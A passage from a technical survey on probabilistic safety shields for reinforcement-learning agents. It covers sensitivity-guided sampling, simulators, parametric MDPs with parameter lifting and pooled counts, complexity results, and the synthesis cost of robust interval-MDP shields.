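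In their example, a vehicle follows a fixed route to collect a package and deliver it to a warehouse. It crosses several types of terrain, each with its own unknown probability of slipping. With the estimated probabilities, the trip takes 25.51 steps on average, while the true figure is 21.62. The question is which terrain to sample next:

| Terrain | Samples so far | Estimated slip probability | Change in trip length per unit of slip probability | Change in upper bound from one more sample |
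|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.42 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.53 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.41 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

The trip length depends most on terrain 4, where an increase of 0.01 in the slip probability adds about 0.23 steps. But that terrain already has 60 samples, so another one would hardly narrow its interval. Terrain 1 has only 12 samples, and one more is expected to lower the worst-case trip length by 2.74 steps, about 40 times as much as one more from terrain 4. Terrain 3 is irrelevant because the vehicle's route never crosses it.

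Badings and colleagues get the last column by treating the sample sizes as the model's parameters, since the interval widths depend on them. They first find the worst-case distribution in every state. This distribution lies at a corner of the uncertainty set, where certain bounds limit it, and a small change in the sample sizes usually doesn't change which bounds these are. The worst-case value then follows from a system of linear equations, which the program can differentiate. The derivative may not exist if two next states are equally bad, because many ways of dividing probability between them then give the same worst case.

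Calculating every derivative takes a long time in a model with thousands of parameters, but a designer needs only the largest ones. Badings and colleagues find these with a single linear program. For a robust model with 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, computing the worst-case value took 340 seconds and computing all the derivatives took another 160 seconds, but finding and computing only the largest derivative took 3.5 seconds. A robust model with 80,000 states exceeded the one-hour limit before the sensitivity analysis could start.

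The method was designed for expected rewards under a fixed policy, not for shields, but the same calculation applies to the risk of an action. Take the earlier crossing with three outcomes. In the worst case, the upper bound for a crash ($u=0.10$) and the lower bound for the far side ($l=0.5$) are in force, and stalling, with a safety value of 0.8, takes the rest:

$$0.8\,(1-u-l)+l=0.8-0.8\,u+0.2\,l=0.82.$$

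Lowering the upper bound on the crash probability by one percentage point raises the robust value by 0.008, while raising the lower bound on the probability of reaching the far side by the same amount raises it by only 0.002. Slightly narrowing the interval for stalling has no effect. The crash bound is therefore the most useful one to tighten, whether with data or with an expert's help.

However, these figures describe small changes, and the designer can't tell from them whether an action will ever meet the threshold. Even if the crash probability were known to be exactly 0.01, the robust value would be only 0.892, below a required 0.90. The designer would also have to raise the lower bound for the far side.

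Badings and colleagues report that sensitivities can effectively guide sampling for learning a Markov chain with hundreds of unknown parameters. They can reduce the number of times a shielded agent has to try forbidden actions, but they don't make any of those tries safe. The shield often blocks the transitions that affect risk most, so the designer still needs a coin toss, a supervised test or a simulator to collect the samples.

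### Collecting the data in a simulator

Most of the difficulty disappears if accidents during data collection do no harm. Suilen and colleagues assume their agent can sample freely from the true MDP, so it can explore with an optimistic policy. They point out that earlier methods, which collected data with a robust policy, can take longer to find an optimal one. Their method also needs fewer samples because it updates only transitions on paths to the target states, since the others don't affect whether the agent meets its specification.

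In practice, samples without real-world risk come from a simulator, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used one both to learn the intervals and to train the agent. But these intervals describe the simulator's probabilities, which may differ from those on a real street. If a crossing has a 1% crash risk in the simulator, the Clopper-Pearson interval after 10,000 simulated crossings runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. If the real risk is 6%, the shield will permit the crossing, and the designer won't be able to detect the error from the narrow interval. A cautious designer would treat the simulator's result as an expert's range, add a margin for the differences between simulation and reality, and update the range with data from real crossings.

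### Where a narrower expert range would be enough

This problem arises only when the expert's range for an action includes the shield's threshold, so that the range doesn't settle whether the action is acceptable. If an engineer can justify an upper bound of 4% for the crossing, a shield with a 5% threshold permits it from the first day, and the robot collects data during its normal work. If the lower bound is 6%, the crossing is already known to be unacceptable, so there is no reason to explore it.

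Experts don't need to provide such a range for every action. It is most useful for actions that lead to unexplored parts of the environment, like the crossing north of the town. Once the robot is allowed to cross there, it can learn about the roads beyond from its own experience, provided that their risks are acceptable or the designer has another way to explore them.

A range can help even if it includes the threshold. With a footbridge as the baseline and a 5% limit for each mission, lowering the upper bound from almost 100% to 10% lets the robot cross ten times as often, although it changes nothing under a threshold shield.

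In gravity, the oracle shield, which in effect has perfect ranges from the start, led to 11.59 more reward than the default shield at about the same risk. This difference is a rough estimate of how much reward perfect ranges could add. Expert ranges that are correct but imperfect would probably add only part of it. In crossroads, they could add nothing, because the agent already takes the safe road under the default shield and no other road is acceptable.

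## What is gained by sharing parameters between transitions?

A robot's wheels may slip with the same probability in hundreds of places. An interval model gives each place its own range, while a parametric model uses one unknown probability for them all. With a parametric model, a shield can ignore worst cases in which the probability is high in one place and low in another, and it can combine data from every place into one estimate. Finding the exact worst case for a shared probability is computationally hard in general, and excluding those inconsistent cases helps less as data narrow the range. Combining the data takes almost no computation, but it can make a shield dangerous if the slip probability actually differs between places.

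### One slip probability in two places

Suppose the robot drives along a canal and its wheels slip on each move with probability $p$, which an expert puts between 0.1 and 0.9. The robot falls in only if it slips sideways onto the kerbstone and then, on the next move, grips and drives over the edge, so the probability of falling in is $p(1-p)$.

If both moves share one value of $p$, the risk is highest at $p=0.5$, where it is 0.25. In an interval model, the slip probability can differ between moves, so the worst case is 0.9 on the first move and 0.1 on the second. The calculated risk is then $0.9\times(1-0.1)=0.81$, which no single value of $p$ can produce.

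| Range of $p$ | Worst case with one $p$ | Worst case with separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.3025 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.2601 |

For a range of $0.5\pm w$, the separate intervals give $0.25+w+w^2$, so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the width. With a risk limit of 30%, a shield that uses the shared parameter permits the manoeuvre without any data, while an interval shield permits it only when $w$ falls below about 0.048. Narrowing the range that far takes about 810 recorded moves by Hoeffding's inequality with 95% confidence, if exactly half are slips.

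The error can only make the shield too cautious, because the interval model contains every MDP that the parametric model allows. In *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) compare the interval model to a coin whose chance of heads depends on what the person tossing it remembers.

Sharing a parameter doesn't always change the worst case. If the robot fell in only after slipping twice, the risk would be $p^2$, and both calculations would give 0.81. Separate intervals overstate the worst-case risk only when a high value is worse in one state and a low value is worse in another. A designer can check for this by looking at which end of the range the worst case uses in each state. If it is the same end everywhere, the interval result is exact.

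The effect of a conflict grows with the number of steps. For an accident that requires five slips and five grips, the true worst-case probability is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. If $p$ is between 0.45 and 0.55, separate intervals give a probability 2.6 times as high. Even with $p$ between 0.49 and 0.51, the result is 22% too high.

### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting, a technique introduced in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016), is based on replacing a shared parameter with separate ones. Jansen, Junges and Katoen explain it with a small Markov chain in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022). Their example works as follows if we treat the target state as a crash.

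The system moves from its start state to state A with probability $x$ and otherwise to state B. From A, it crashes with probability $1-y$ and otherwise moves to B. From B, it returns to A with probability $y$ and otherwise stops safely. The parameter $x$ lies between 0.1 and 0.8, and $y$ between 0.4 and 0.7. The question is whether the crash probability is at most 80% for all these values.

In state A, a low $y$ makes a crash more likely. In state B, a high $y$ does, because it sends the system back to A. Lifting removes this conflict in three steps:

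1. It gives each state its own copy of the parameter, so $y$ becomes $y_A$ and $y_B$.
2. In each state, it keeps only the lowest and highest value of the copy and treats them as two actions.
3. It solves the resulting MDP for the highest crash probability, using the same kind of step as for interval models.

The worst choice is $x=0.8$, $y_A=0.4$ and $y_B=0.7$. If $a$ and $b$ are the crash probabilities from A and B, then

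$$a=0.6+0.4\,b,\qquad b=0.7\,a,$$

which gives $a=5/6$ and $b=7/12$. From the start, the crash probability is $0.8a+0.2b=47/60$, or 78.3%. This is below 80%, so the limit holds for every permitted pair of $x$ and $y$. With a single $y$, the true maximum is only 62.9%, at $y=0.4$. The overestimate does no harm here, but with a limit of 70% lifting would give no answer.

Lifting can ignore the values between the two ends of a parameter's range only if each transition's formula always rises or always falls as the parameter increases. The formula $p(1-p)$ on a single transition breaks this rule because it peaks in the middle. The canal example satisfies it because the slip and the grip are separate transitions. The parameters' ranges must also be independent of each other. In their survey, Jansen and colleagues call these conditions mild and report that almost all examples in the literature meet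 them.

If the model has actions, as a shield's model does, lifting produces the game that defines the robust value, in which an opponent picks the ends of the ranges. A program written for interval shields therefore needs no changes to solve a lifted parametric model.

### Splitting the range

When lifting gives no clear answer, the program can divide the range of the parameter and lift each piece separately. Within a small piece, the copies can't differ much. For the canal manoeuvre, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9, the largest result over all pieces falls as follows:

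| Equal pieces | Highest calculated risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.275 |

The program needs to split only the pieces that are still undecided. With a limit of 32%, the two outer quarters of the range pass at 27%, but the two middle quarters, at 35%, do not yet pass. After one more split, the remaining pieces pass too. The program has then solved 11 lifted models, and the manoeuvre is acceptable for every $p$ in the expert's range.

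If some values of $p$ exceed the limit, splitting also shows where they lie. Practical tools first test a few individual values, then look for large pieces in which all the tested values gave the same result.

Splitting takes much more computation when there are many parameters, because halving each of 15 parameter ranges once produces 32,768 pieces. Jansen and colleagues conclude that lifting works very well with up to about 15 parameters, or when the parameters conflict little. For three networks with eight parameters each, a program classified 80–90% of the parameter space in about 100 to 1,000 seconds.

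Lifting can be slow even when a model has only one parameter. On a model of a self-correcting computer network with 33 states, it classified 64% of the parameter range within milliseconds but only another 2% in the following hour. A solver that worked directly with the equations classified at least 99% in 15 seconds. But on a circuit model with two parameters and 178 states, lifting did better than the solver.

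### A safe policy for each value is not enough

Most of this research is about whether a given system is safe, but a shield must also account for what the agent will do next. This makes careless splitting risky.

Suppose a robot can enter a room with two exits. The left exit causes a crash with probability $p$ and the right exit with probability $1-p$. On dry days $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and on icy days it is between 0.8 and 0.9. The robot can't tell which kind of day it is. A program that computes a separate shield for each range finds a worst-case risk of 20% both times, because the left exit is safer on dry days and the right exit is safer on icy days. With a risk limit of 25%, both shields permit entering the room.

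Once inside, the robot doesn't know which exit to take. Either exit has a worst-case risk of 90%, and choosing by a fair coin toss gives a risk of exactly 50%. Each kind of day has a safe policy, but no single policy is safe on both.

The program can avoid this error by first choosing one fallback policy, such as the safest policy under the lifted model. It then uses splitting only to calculate the risk of taking an action and following that policy afterwards. It permits the action only if this risk stays within the limit in every piece, so every permitted action has a safe continuation that doesn't depend on knowing $p$. This method may miss a better fallback policy.

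Memory can also help. A robot that has slipped on eight of its last ten moves has good reason to think the day is icy, and could choose its exit accordingly. It can't learn this way in an interval model where every visit may have a new probability, because past slips don't help predict the next one.

### Why exact answers are hard

To avoid the error of separate intervals altogether, a program has to find the worst value of each parameter for the whole model at once. For a fixed policy, the risk is a fraction of two polynomials in the parameters. In the example with states A and B, it is

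$$\frac{x+(1-x)\,y}{1+y}.$$

With only a few parameters, a program can often compute this formula and then search for its maximum. Jansen and colleagues describe a circuit model with about 300,000 states for which this took about 90 seconds, although the result had 4,640 terms. The formula can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. For example, if a chain survives $n$ steps with probabilities $1-x_1$ to $1-x_n$, the probability of surviving all of them has $2^n$ terms when multiplied out.

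Other methods avoid writing out the formula, but the problem itself is hard. Winkler, Junges and colleagues (2019), in *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, prove that almost any question about polynomials can be turned into a question about a parametric Markov chain. For example, they rewrite the polynomial $-2x^2y+y$ as

$$2(1-x)xy+2(1-x)y+2(1-y)+y-2.$$

Adding 2 to the polynomial $-2x^2y+y$ and dividing by 8 gives a weighted sum of products of $x$, $1-x$, $y$ and $1-y$, with positive weights that add up to 7/8. A Markov chain can choose each product with probability equal to its weight, then take one step for each factor, with that factor as the step's probability. The chain reaches its target with probability $(-2x^2y+y+2)/8$, so any method that finds the highest probability of reaching the target can also maximise the polynomial.

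As a result, deciding whether some parameter values make the probability at least a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. Such problems are complete for the existential theory of the reals, which makes them at least as hard as every problem in NP. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of these problems, lists the case of chains without loops. The proof also works for chains whose only unknown probabilities have the form $x$ or $1-x$.

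The precise result depends on what the designer asks:

| Question | Many parameters | Fixed number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| For a fixed policy, can the risk reach the limit? | As hard as finding polynomial roots | Polynomial time |
| For a fixed policy, can the risk exceed the limit? | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Are there values at which every policy exceeds the limit? | As hard as finding polynomial roots | In NP |

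The last question remains this hard even in models without loops where the agent makes only one decision. A negative answer guarantees only that each value has a safe policy, which was not enough in the room with two exits, because a shield needs one policy that is safe for all values. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) cites a proof that finding the best such policy that uses no memory is NP-hard even with two fully known environments, such as one dry and one icy day.

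These results describe the worst case. A robot whose risks depend on one slip probability and one brake failure rate has only two parameters, so checking a fixed policy exactly takes polynomial time. Still, small models can be slow in practice. Engelen and colleagues used two general-purpose solvers to check whether an optimal policy could ever use a given action in a grid with 25 states and a single parameter. One solver took six hours to establish that the action couldn't be discarded, and the other had no answer after twelve. Engelen and colleagues note that a more compact encoding might be faster.

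### Pooling the counts

Sharing parameters has a statistical benefit even if none of these problems is solved. If 25 state-action pairs have the same slip probability, every move in any of them helps estimate it. If the robot samples each pair equally often, pooling gives 25 times as many samples. The Hoeffding interval is then five times narrower than one for a single pair, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. With 100 samples of each pair and 95% confidence, the half-width falls from 0.136 to 0.027.

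The actual advantage is slightly larger because, with separate intervals, the designer has to divide the allowed error among 25 estimates, which increases each half-width to 0.186. A shared parameter needs only one estimate, so the pooled interval is almost seven times narrower.

Pooling the data also reduces the error of lifting. If the robot slips on half of its moves, the pooled interval for the slip probability is 0.473 to 0.527. Lifting, which gives each transition a separate copy of the parameter, then yields a worst-case risk of 27.8% for the canal manoeuvre, compared with the exact value of 25%. A designer with pooled data therefore often gains little from an exact calculation.

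State-action pairs with little data gain the most. A robot may have crossed an open square thousands of times but never driven along the canal, because its shield forbids that. If its wheels slip equally often in both places, the shield needs no separate data from the canal. Pooling can therefore solve part of the exploration problem without requiring the robot to make forbidden moves.

Engelen and colleagues pool two state-action pairs only if all the formulas for their outcomes match, so that the combined estimates still add up to one. Schnitzer and colleagues also pool single transitions with the same formula, even if the other outcomes differ. Neither rule pools a transition labelled $p$ with one labelled $2p$, although both contain information about $p$. A designer could use both transitions by computing an interval for $2p$, halving its ends, and intersecting the result with the interval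 for $p$. The allowed error then has to cover both intervals.

### How much data pooling saved

Engelen and colleagues measured the effect of pooling on SPIBB, which changes the old policy only where an action has enough samples. An action that appears three times can meet the usual minimum of 200 samples with pooling if actions with matching formulas appear another 197 times.

They tested it on five benchmarks:

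| Benchmark | States | Actions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| Resource gathering | 376 | 4 | 1 |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | 0 |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 300 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,321 | 3 | 9 |

In gridworld, the agent moves in the intended direction with probability $p$ and in each of the other directions with probability $(1-p)/3$. In rock-paper-scissors, it plays 20 rounds against an opponent whose choice depends on the agent's previous move. Engelen and colleagues ran each experiment with 1,024 random seeds and reported the average result and the averages of the worst 10% and worst 1%.

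In gridworld and rock-paper-scissors, pooling cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100. This is plausible for gridworld, where about 100 state-action pairs share one parameter. If the data were spread evenly across these pairs, pooling would reach the minimum with about a hundredth of the samples, and rarely visited pairs benefit even more.

Pooling made no difference in Pac-Man, which has no parameters to share. The graph-based pruning described earlier saved about two orders of magnitude in both Pac-Man and Taxi. Taxi was the only benchmark where both pooling and pruning helped, and using them together gave the best result.

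In Taxi, resource gathering and rock-paper-scissors, some of the new policies performed worse than the old one, and pooling also made these losses larger. The pairs did share a parameter in these tests, but when an estimate was wrong by chance, the error affected many pairs at once. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the minimum number of samples from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the effect while keeping the savings.

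Engelen and colleagues point out that all these losses were within the method's guaranteed limit. For rock-paper-scissors with a minimum of 200, however, that limit is 41.36 points, and no policy could have exceeded it, because winning all 20 rounds scores at most 40 points more than losing them all. With a minimum of 1,000, the limit is 19.09 points, still almost half the range.

Whether transitions have separate intervals or share a parameter, 95% confidence leaves a 5% chance that something in the model is wrong, which can make the shield fail. With separate intervals, perhaps only one misses its true value, but an error in a shared parameter affects every transition that uses it.

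### When places are not alike

A more serious problem arises if the expert is wrong about which transitions share a parameter. Suppose a path has 25 stretches. On 24 of them the robot slips on 2% of its moves, but on the last one, under a dripping bridge, it slips on 30%. The expert assigns the same parameter to all 25.

After 100 moves on each stretch, the robot has slipped about 78 times in 2,500 moves, or 3.1%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 5.8%. If a slip under the bridge lands the robot in the canal and the limit on that risk is 10%, the shield permits driving there because 5.8% is below the limit, even though the actual risk is 30%.

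More data won't correct the error, because they only narrow the interval around 3.1%, which is the average over all the stretches and not the slip probability of any of them. If the expert also gave a range of 1% to 5% for the parameter, the data would seem to confirm it, so LUI would find no prior-data conflict. Separate intervals would have revealed the danger, because 30 slips in 100 moves give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 21% to 40%.

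The problem is worse if the robot has never driven under the bridge, because the shield then relies entirely on the other 24 stretches and there is no data to check the expert's assumption against. Pooling is most useful for untried actions, which are also the ones where nobody can test whether it is justified. The designer needs another reason to believe that the places are alike, such as the same surface, drainage and wheels.

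### Testing a shared parameter

Where data exist, the program can keep separate counts alongside the pooled ones and compare them. The standard way to compare all the stretches at once is a chi-squared test, which checks whether the frequencies differ more than chance would explain. Testing each stretch separately also shows which ones differ.

Suppose the other stretches have established a slip rate of about 2%. Dividing an allowed false-alarm rate of 5% among 25 stretches leaves 0.2% for each. Three slips in ten moves have a probability of only 0.09% at a true rate of 2%, so the program could separate the stretch under the bridge from the others after about ten moves. If its true rate were 4% instead of 30%, detecting the difference would take around 600 moves. (A program that repeats the test after every move needs a stricter rule, for the same reason that repeated updates need confidence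 sequences.)

Passing the test doesn't prove that the probabilities are equal, because the test can miss small differences. A designer can allow for such differences by asking the expert for a weaker statement, for example that the slip probabilities of any two stretches differ by at most two percentage points. The average lies between the lowest and highest probabilities, so every stretch's probability is within two points of it. The program pools the data to compute an interval for the average, then widens that interval by two points on each side.

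With 50 slips in 2,500 moves, the upper Clopper-Pearson bound on the average is 2.6%, which becomes 4.6% after widening. A single stretch with two slips in 100 moves, taken on its own, has an upper bound of 7.0%. A shield with a 5% limit would therefore permit the action under the weaker form of sharing but not with separate data.

The extra two points never disappear, so the interval from a stretch's own data eventually becomes narrower than the pooled one. The designer can keep the intersection of the two intervals and divide the allowed error between them. If they don't overlap, the program should stop pooling that stretch and use only the stretch's own data.

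### Parameters that change between deployments

So far, the parameter has had one unknown value. But wind strength varies from day to day, and a designer may care more about how a drone performs on most days than on the worst imaginable one. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a way to design for most days by sampling a finite number of parameter values and computing a policy that is robust to all of them.

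Schnitzer and colleagues consider the harder case in which the program never learns the parameter values or the transition probabilities, and sees only records of what happened in each sampled environment. For the drone, each environment would be a day with its own weather. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the sampled days into a training set and a verification set.
2. Learn a policy from the training set.
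3. For each day in the verification set, estimate an interval MDP and compute the policy's worst-case performance in it.
4. Take the lowest of these results as the guaranteed performance, and calculate how likely a new day is to fall below it.

The calculation in the last step builds on the fact that if more than 1.5% of all days were worse than the worst day in a sample of 300, the chance of drawing such a sample would be below 1%. But the program has only estimated intervals for each day's performance, and some of them may be wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow for a few wrong intervals, which raises the figure from 1.5% to 2.7%.

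The experiments cover six benchmarks, five of them with 300 sampled environments for verification. In the drone benchmark, which has 15 parameters and 4,096 states, the guaranteed probability of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle was 71.0%, and the true probability in the worst sampled environment was 71.1%. With 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of new environments should fall below the guarantee, and the measured share was 0.3%. The designer can raise the guarantee by ignoring the ten worst sampled environments, but the bound on the share of new environments that fall below it then rises to 7.5%.

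The method's verification step largely avoids the pessimism of separate intervals. Each interval MDP describes one day, on which the wind had a single set of parameter values, and with enough data its intervals are narrow. One of the two training methods loses this advantage because it merges the intervals from all the training days, so the worst case can again combine calm weather in one place with a storm in another. Schnitzer and colleagues also tried a reinforcement-learning method that trains one policy directly on the sampled environments.

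The guarantees required up to a million simulated trajectories in each environment. A real drone could hardly make that many flights in the same weather and then repeat them on 300 days. The method also certifies a finished policy rather than restricting an agent while it learns. A designer could use the verification step to certify a shield's fallback policy, but this would replace the robust shield's guarantee for every value in the range with a guarantee for most days.

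### Shields proved for every parameter value

In Feng's framework for adaptive shielding, the parameters of the expert's rule represent what the agent currently knows, and the computer-checked proof must hold for all their permitted values.

For example, a vehicle at speed $v$ that brakes with deceleration $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. If tests show that $b$ is at least $b_{\min}$, a rule can permit any speed for which $v^2/(2b_{\min})$ is at most the distance to the obstacle. The proof that the vehicle can stop in time is the same for every positive $b_{\min}$. At a distance of 16 metres, the rule permits speeds up to 8 metres per second when $b_{\min}$ is 2 metres per second squared, and up to about 11.3 when further tests raise $b_{\min}$ to 4.

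When the intervals change, an MDP shield has to be recomputed, while a proved rule needs only the new value of $b_{\min}$. The rule can also describe continuous quantities such as speed without dividing them into states. But the expert has to find the rule and prove it, which requires much more knowledge of the system than listing transitions and ranges.

The two approaches also treat chance differently. In the braking example, the rule is safe whenever $b$ is at least $b_{\min}$, so the remaining risk is that the tests gave a wrong bound. An MDP shield has that risk too, but it also allows some actions that can cause an accident even when the model is correct.

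### Sharing parameters in a learning shield

A designer could add pooling to an existing shielding loop with few changes. The program would keep one set of counts for each parameter, compute an interval for the parameter from those counts, and use the formulas to convert the parameter intervals into intervals for the individual transitions. Any shield for interval MDPs could then use these transition intervals. The shield would ignore the remaining dependence between transitions, which would make it more cautious but keep the computation manageable.

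Engelen and colleagues propose combining parametric models and intervals in a similar way in future work on fixed datasets, and describe the exact benefits as an open question. Neither they nor Schnitzer and colleagues test a shield on an agent that is still learning. Brorholt and colleagues do, but their shields start from intervals for separate transitions, as do the other interval shields described so far, including those of Huynh and colleagues. These papers therefore do not measure how much a probabilistic shield for a parametric MDP would help during training.

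The savings from fixed datasets may not carry over directly to a learning loop, where pooling makes better use of existing records but also changes which actions the shield permits, and therefore which data the agent collects next. If the parameters really are shared, data from harmless moves can lead the shield to permit routes that the agent would otherwise have had to explore by taking forbidden actions. If they aren't, the agent may reach the dripping bridge sooner than with separate intervals.

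## Does synthesis stay tractable as the bounds shrink?

Each time data narrow the intervals, a program can compute a less cautious shield, so the total computing time grows with the number of updates. Narrowing the intervals doesn't change the size of the model, because the states, actions and transitions stay the same. The time each computation takes depends mainly on the kind of shield. Reed and Lahijanian computed a pruned shield for a satellite model with 51,450 states in less than five minutes, but searching for the largest possible set of safe actions can take over an hour on a model with 567 states.

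### The cost of one sweep

Threshold and budget shields both need the worst-case risk $\beta$, which a program finds by sweeping repeatedly over the model. Compared with an ordinary MDP, the main extra work is sorting each action's outcomes by value. Sorting five outcomes takes at most seven comparisons, so a robust sweep takes little more computation than an ordinary one.

A general-purpose linear programming solver could find the same worst case, but more slowly. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a running time proportional to $n\log n$ for sorting $n$ outcomes, and to $n^{3.5}$ times the number of bits in the input for solving the linear program. Its uncertainty sets have the same margin around the probability of every outcome of an action, which is the shape that Hoeffding's inequality produces.

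With a fixed horizon, the number of sweeps equals the number of steps, so the default shield of Brorholt and colleagues takes 100 sweeps however wide the intervals are. Without a horizon, narrower intervals can increase the number of sweeps. Suppose a robot faces a hazard at every step and cannot stop, so its risk of crashing over unlimited time is 100%. With the default interval, the worst-case crash probability per step is 99.99%, and a program that starts from a risk of zero is within 0.01 percentage points of the right answer after one sweep. If data lower the upper bound to 1%, the program takes 459 sweeps to get within one percentage point.

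### What the polynomial-time results cover

Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013) proved in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* that an interval MDP can be checked against a PCTL formula in time polynomial in the size of the model and the formula. The earlier method turned every corner of an uncertainty set into a separate action, and the number of corners can grow exponentially. Their method instead solves a convex optimisation problem, which also handles other convex sets, such as ellipsoids.

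A finished shield fixes a set of allowed actions for each state. To check the shield, a designer uses a program that deletes the forbidden actions and then tests whether every remaining policy meets the specification under all the probabilities in the model.

The result is weaker for specifications with a time limit. In a Markov chain with exact probabilities, a program can square the transition matrix 20 times to compute probabilities about a million steps ahead. With intervals, the worst probabilities may differ at each step, so the program needs about a million sweeps, one per step. Puggelli and colleagues note that time limits are usually small in practice.

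Computing $\beta$ is harder in theory because the agent minimises the risk while nature maximises it. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies the corresponding problem for discounted rewards, with uncertainty sets that include intervals. Evaluating one fixed policy takes polynomial time. Deciding whether any policy guarantees a given value is in NP, but a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The proof lets nature choose the next state freely, which corresponds to intervals from 0 to 1, so it doesn't settle whether narrow intervals make the problem easier.

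The difficulty disappears if the discount factor is fixed, because Pérez shows that policy iteration then takes polynomial time. This method starts with any policy, computes its worst-case value, switches each state to the best action given those values, and repeats until nothing changes. For sets with equal margins, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues prove the stronger result that the number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have.

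Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, extend this to sets that limit the sum of the absolute differences from the estimates. They also explain why policy iteration stops. The error shrinks by at least the discount factor $\gamma$ in each round. After

$$L=\lfloor\log_\gamma(1-\gamma)\rfloor+1$$

rounds, it is too small for the policy to still contain the action that was causing the largest loss. At least one state-action pair therefore drops out for good every $L$ rounds, and the number of rounds is at most roughly $L$ times the number of pairs.

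A discount factor can be read as the probability that a mission continues after each step. At $\gamma=0.5$, a mission lasts two steps on average and $L$ is 2. At $\gamma=0.99$, it lasts 100 steps and $L$ is 459, so a model with 2,000 states and four actions could need up to about 3.7 million rounds. In practice, policy iteration is much faster. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, it took only a low double-digit number of rounds on four standard benchmarks with up to 256 states. On a fifth, built to be difficult, the number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of states. Their main results use $\gamma=0.5$, but they report similar trends for the other discount factors they tried.

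The budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limits the risk over an undiscounted mission of unlimited length. Repeated sweeps still work there, but these bounds on policy iteration don't cover that case, so they don't give the number of sweeps needed.

### Searching for the largest shield

Huynh and colleagues look for the shield that permits the most state-action pairs. Their integer program has a variable $y_{s,a}$ for each pair, which is 1 if the shield permits the action and 0 otherwise, and a variable $x_s$ for each state, which is the success probability that the shield guarantees from that state. For every permitted action, $x_s$ must not exceed the action's worst-case value. Huynh and colleagues write this condition in two ways.

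The vertex encoding has one inequality for each corner $v$ of the uncertainty set:

$$x_s\le\sum_{s'}P^{(v)}(s,a,s')\,x_{s'}+M(1-y_{s,a}).$$

$M$ is a constant large enough that the inequality always holds when the shield forbids the action. At a corner, every outcome except at most one has a probability equal to its lower or upper bound, and the remaining outcome gets the rest of the probability. There are at most two corners with two outcomes, but up to 1,260 with ten and 24,024 with 14.

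The dual encoding avoids listing the corners. Let $l_i$ and $u_i$ be the bounds for outcome $i$, and $x_i$ its value. For any number $\lambda$, the worst-case value is at least

$$\lambda+\sum_i l_i\max(0,\,x_i-\lambda)-\sum_i u_i\max(0,\,\lambda-x_i).$$

This holds because the probabilities add up to one, so the expected value is $\lambda$ plus the average of $x_i-\lambda$. Outcomes better than $\lambda$ have at least their lower-bound probability, and worse ones have at most their upper-bound probability. For the three-outcome crossing, with values 0, 0.8 and 1, $\lambda=0.5$ gives 0.76, while $\lambda=0.8$, the value of stalling, gives 0.82, the worst case found earlier by sorting. The solver has to find only one suitable $\lambda$ for each action, and the number of inequalities grows linearly with the number of outcomes.

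Huynh and colleagues timed both encodings on a laptop. The table shows some of their results:

| Model | States | Constraints, vertex | Constraints, dual | Seconds, vertex | Seconds, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, up to 10 outcomes | 328 | 110,398 | 31,010 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Aircraft, up to 14 outcomes | 640 | 2,814,507 | 60,163 | 145.4 | 4.3 |
| Vehicle, size 5 | 279 | 1,370 | 8,274 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
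| Vehicle, size 6 | 411 | 2,050 | 15,755 | 46.3 | 218.6 |
| Vehicle, size 7 | 567 | 2,858 | 22,071 | 2,564.7 | 4,030.2 |
| Warehouse, largest | 11,012 | 26,049 | 146,261 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Obstacles, largest | 113,036 | 226,724 | 1,132,840 | 3.2 | 14.8 |

Huynh and colleagues conclude that the dual encoding scales better on large models. This is true when actions have many outcomes, as in the two larger aircraft models, but the vertex encoding was faster in the other ten of their twelve tests.

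### Why a small model can be hard

The vertex encoding took about 800 times as long on the vehicle model, which has 567 states, as on the obstacle model, which has 113,036. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the vehicle model's more complex structure and how it represents communication, but their figures suggest a more specific explanation.

A shield has to permit at least one action in every state, so the solver has no decision to make in a state with only one action. The obstacle model has 88 more state-action pairs than states, so at most 88 states have a choice of actions. The vehicle model has 976 more pairs than states. The warehouse model has 4,006 more, but its shield permits 99.9% of the actions in the reachable states with a choice, so the solver can accept nearly all of them. In the vehicle model, it has to reject about two thirds. Synthesis seems to be hard when many states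 have a choice and the specification rules out a large share of the actions, because permitting one action can then use up the allowed risk that another would need.

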